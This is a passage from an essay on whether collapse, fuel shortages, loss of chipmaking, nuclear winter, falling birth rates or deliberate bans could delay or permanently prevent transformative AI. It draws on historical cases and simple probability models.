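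The United States lost a skill of this kind without any disaster. It stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1990. When it needed more a decade later, few of the experienced staff remained and the records were incomplete. Engineers spent years restoring production before they discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity no one had known mattered.

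### Energy for a second industrial revolution

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since extracted much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a new civilisation would therefore have to develop differently. According to MacAskill, Dartnell's (2015) essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* concludes that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

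Rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult partly because inventions build on earlier ones. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and people improved them because coal was cheap. In *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell doubts that a society could build precise internal combustion engines without first learning from simpler steam engines. Another difficulty is that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to make steam but can't easily produce the temperatures of a blast furnace. According to *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, modern industry has few good ways to get such heat except by burning something, though the fuel need not be coal or oil.

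Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains to rebuild industry after a collapse. She told Wiblin and Harris that a single surface mine, probably in Montana, has more coal than people used between about 1770 and 1830. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood, as Brazil's industry still does on a large scale. Charcoal requires a lot of land. The historian Tony Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales in 1850 would have required woodland one and a half times their combined area. A small population would have vast forests, so land would be less of a problem until industry grew, and by then people might have rebuilt hydroelectric dams.

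Fuel shortages are therefore more likely to lengthen a recovery than to rule it out. MacAskill treats the risk as one reason to stop burning coal now, so that survivors would have some left. In a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Clover (2022) thought many people would find that reason absurd or at least too abstract.

### Making advanced chips again

A society could recover cars, vaccines and electric light and still be unable to build modern AI. Rodriguez agreed with Wiblin that survivors would be much less likely to regain technology like laptops. A farmer can replace a combine harvester with simpler tools, but no simple tool does the job of an advanced processor. Most of what chipmakers know is in private digital files or in the experience of their staff, so public libraries would not preserve it.

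Chipmakers took 72 years to get from the first transistor to mass production with extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2019. People rebuilding the industry could avoid many dead ends if they knew which methods had worked, but they would still have to repeat many of the steps, because the machines that make each generation of chips rely on earlier chips.

Survivors would also need a large, rich economy to rebuild chip factories. If 80 million survivors each produced $1,000 worth of goods a year, their total output would be $80 billion, not much more than the $60–64 billion TSMC planned to invest in 2026. Most would be busy growing food, and few could buy the computers and telephones whose sales helped pay for chip factories the first time.

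The rebuilders might need less compute than today's companies if they still had published descriptions of efficient algorithms. Copies of current AI models could also survive on solar-powered computers. These models would be very useful for answering questions about metalworking or chemistry for as long as the hardware lasted, which might be only a decade or two.

### Why a modern collapse could be worse

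Past collapses were often milder than their reputation suggests. Kemp, who researches collapse at Cambridge, describes in *The rewards of ruin* how people in continental Europe grew taller and had healthier teeth after the fall of Rome. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, most measures of living standards improved faster there than in neighbouring countries. Kemp thinks later generations have a distorted view of collapse because officials and the rich, who lost most, wrote the records.

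These improvements are not evidence that AI development would recover. Ordinary people did better partly because nobody taxed their grain and many left crowded cities. An economy of independent farmers may be healthier than an empire, but it can't support a chip industry, which needs cities, long-distance trade and large investments.

In another essay for Aeon, Kemp gives four reasons to expect a modern collapse to be worse:

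- People depend more on public infrastructure. A power cut in New York in 1977 led to arson and looting, while few residents would have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877.
- Individuals know less about how to meet their own needs, because institutions and groups hold most modern knowledge.
- Weapons are far more destructive. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell.
- Closer connections between countries help failures spread.

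According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp's 2025 book *Goliath's Curse* compares modern society to a ladder without rungs, from which people have further to fall the higher they climb, and Kemp thinks a self-inflicted collapse is its most likely future. The publisher, Penguin, describes such a collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". A review in Peace Magazine, also titled *Goliath's Curse*, suggested that the section on the future might be the book's weakest, because past collapses are not a guide to the future.

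Kemp's four reasons are better evidence that a collapse would be "global" and "swift" than that it would be "irreversible". A collapse that reached every country would leave no rich country to send food and engineers, so recovery would be slower, but this doesn't show that nobody would rebuild over the next thousand years.

Repeated collapses are a stronger reason to doubt recovery. Rodriguez worries about a cycle in which people regain modern technology, fight another devastating war and have to start again. Suppose each rebuilt civilisation has a chance s of developing transformative AI before it collapses, and each collapse has a chance f of being final. The chance that transformative AI never arrives is then:

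(1 − s)f / [s + (1 − s)f]

If 5% of collapses are permanent and each civilisation has a 50% chance of developing transformative AI before it collapses, the chance that it is never developed is about 5%. If each civilisation has only a 10% chance, the figure is 31%. Repeated wars could therefore make it fairly likely that transformative AI is never developed, even if people usually recover, but only if each civilisation has a poor chance of developing it.

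### How the nuclear winter dispute changes the answer

In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could cause a famine that killed more than 5 billion people. They put the toll from a war between India and Pakistan at more than 2 billion. But in a 2018 simulation of a war between India and Pakistan, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that too little smoke would rise high enough to cool the climate for long.

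Rodriguez suspects that if research on nuclear winter is wrong, it overstates the danger, because much of it dates from the 1980s, when arsenals and individual bombs were larger. That criticism applies less to the 2022 estimate, which was based on about 4,400 warheads, fewer than the United States and Russia own today. She accepts that clouds are hard to model and that the cooling could be worse than expected.

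Even under the 2022 estimate, around 3 billion people would survive, many more than in Rodriguez's second case. The dispute therefore has less bearing on whether humanity would survive than on which countries would still have an industrial economy.

If the sceptics are right, a war might destroy American and Russian cities but leave Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands with most of their engineers and factories, unless they were attacked too. Those three countries could perhaps resume advanced chipmaking within ten or twenty years. If Xia and colleagues are right, famine would kill much of the population even in those countries. Australia and New Zealand would have the best chance of feeding themselves, but neither has an advanced chip factory. They would have to rebuild an industry that now relies on specialists from several continents, and the delay could last for many decades or longer.

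### A halt without a disaster

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that innovation could stop for centuries without any war or pandemic. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. As birth rates fall, the population will peak and then shrink, and he expects the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would almost stop and not restart until well after birth rates rose again.

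To estimate how much innovation remains, he supposes that the economy keeps growing for thirty years and then switches at once to a steady decline. Let D be the time the growing economy takes to double and H the time the shrinking one takes to halve. Even over an infinite future, the shrinking economy produces only a finite total. A growing economy that started at the same size would produce that total in a time T:

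T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and assumes that the economy shrinks as fast as the population. The innovation still to come, measured in years of ordinary progress, is T plus the first thirty years.

| Births per woman | Time for the population to halve | Remaining innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
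| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |

If transformative AI needs more progress than this, the model implies it never arrives. If developers build cheap human-level AI first, machines can replace the missing workers and growth continues. Hanson thought it would be quite a challenge to build such AI in time.

The date of the population peak is uncertain. The United Nations' central estimate is 10.3 billion people in 2084, but *Peak human* calls the estimate's assumptions questionable because they require birth rates in many countries to stop falling or rebound. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that world fertility probably fell below the replacement rate in 2023. If the decline began in 2084 and the population then halved every sixty years, Hanson's formula would give 101 years' worth of innovation from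 2026 instead of 73.

His assumption that innovation follows the size of the economy is also doubtful. One reader replied that innovation has driven population growth more than the reverse, and that a much smaller population with better institutions might invent more. Europe after the Black Death partly supports this, since Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press around 1450, when the population was still far below its pre-plague level. AI has also progressed much faster than the economy, with compute doubling in months and the economy in decades.

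A permanent halt would require the population to keep shrinking. In a passage in *Declining fertility rates* (2023), Hanson says that a steady rate of 1.4 births per woman would reduce 10 billion people to none in 1,660 years. He thinks extinction is unlikely but fears that a culture of innovation, once lost, would be hard to restart. Groups with large families might reverse the decline. North America has about 400,000 Amish, for example, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would number 8 billion in under 300 years, but they avoid much modern technology.

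Population decline matters mainly to people who expect AI very late. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, about six years before the decline Hanson describes would begin if the thirty years started now. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner doubts that anyone can forecast population so far ahead, because AI might fill the world with robot workers or change it in ways nobody can imagine.

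### Whether survivors would want to build AI

Survivors of a war over AI, or of a disaster it caused, might decide never to build it again. Wiblin and Rodriguez discussed the novel *Dune*, in which people ban thinking machines after a war against them. Rodriguez doubts that survivors would reject technology in general, because different societies would make different choices, and those that adopted useful inventions would become more powerful.

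Her main example is Japan, which largely closed itself to the outside world in the seventeenth century. In the 1850s American warships forced it to open its ports, and it then modernised within a few decades by studying foreign machines. Its isolation lasted more than two centuries, so a society can refuse technology for a long time if nobody threatens it. The example is less useful for judging how quickly a society could recover, because the Japanese could visit working factories and hire foreign engineers, while survivors of a global collapse would have only ruins and books.

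The nuclear arms race also suggests that fear of a weapon does not stop governments from building it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested nuclear weapons within twenty years of the bombing of Hiroshima. Their leaders wanted the bomb in large part because they had seen what it could do.

A ban on advanced AI would be easier to keep than a ban on technology in general. People could have medicine, cars and simple computers without it, and inspectors could easily find a large chip factory. But every society would have to keep the ban. Suppose there are ten independent societies, each with a 90% chance of keeping it for a century. The chance that all ten keep it is 35% for one century and about 0.5% for five. A single world government with the same 90% chance would have a 59% chance of keeping the ban for five centuries. A permanent ban is therefore most plausible if one government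 rules everyone. Belfield thinks which kind of political system dominates after a recovery is a more important question than whether humanity recovers.

### Delays of years, decades and centuries

| Length of halt | What people would have to lose | Plausible causes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | New chips or investment | A war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, or a severe depression | Past wars and depressions, and the time needed to build factories |
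| Decades | Most advanced industry in the leading countries | A nuclear war with limited cooling, or a long international ban | A few national recoveries, and argument |
| Centuries | Advanced industry everywhere | A severe nuclear winter, a pandemic that kills most people, or a long decline in population | Argument and distant historical comparisons |
| Permanent | Humanity itself, or the ability or wish to build AI | Extinction, repeated collapses or a ban that never ends | Argument alone |

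The best recorded recoveries had outside help. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bombing, but the rest of Japan could send food, materials and workers. West Germany and Japan rebuilt their economies after 1945 with American aid and access to foreign markets. These cases show how quickly skilled people can replace buildings, but not what would happen if every advanced economy collapsed at the same time.

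No disaster in recorded history is known to have killed more than a fifth of humanity. Estimates of recovery after 90% or 99% of people die therefore rely on reasoning about food, libraries and coal, and different assumptions can change them greatly.

The chance that transformative AI would be prevented is just as uncertain. The forecasting panels' figures implied a 3% to 7% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within twenty-four years. If one in ten of those catastrophes caused a global collapse, and one in ten collapses was permanent, the chance of prevention would be 0.03% to 0.07%. Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics alone will permanently destroy humanity's prospects within a century. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.8% over twenty-four years.
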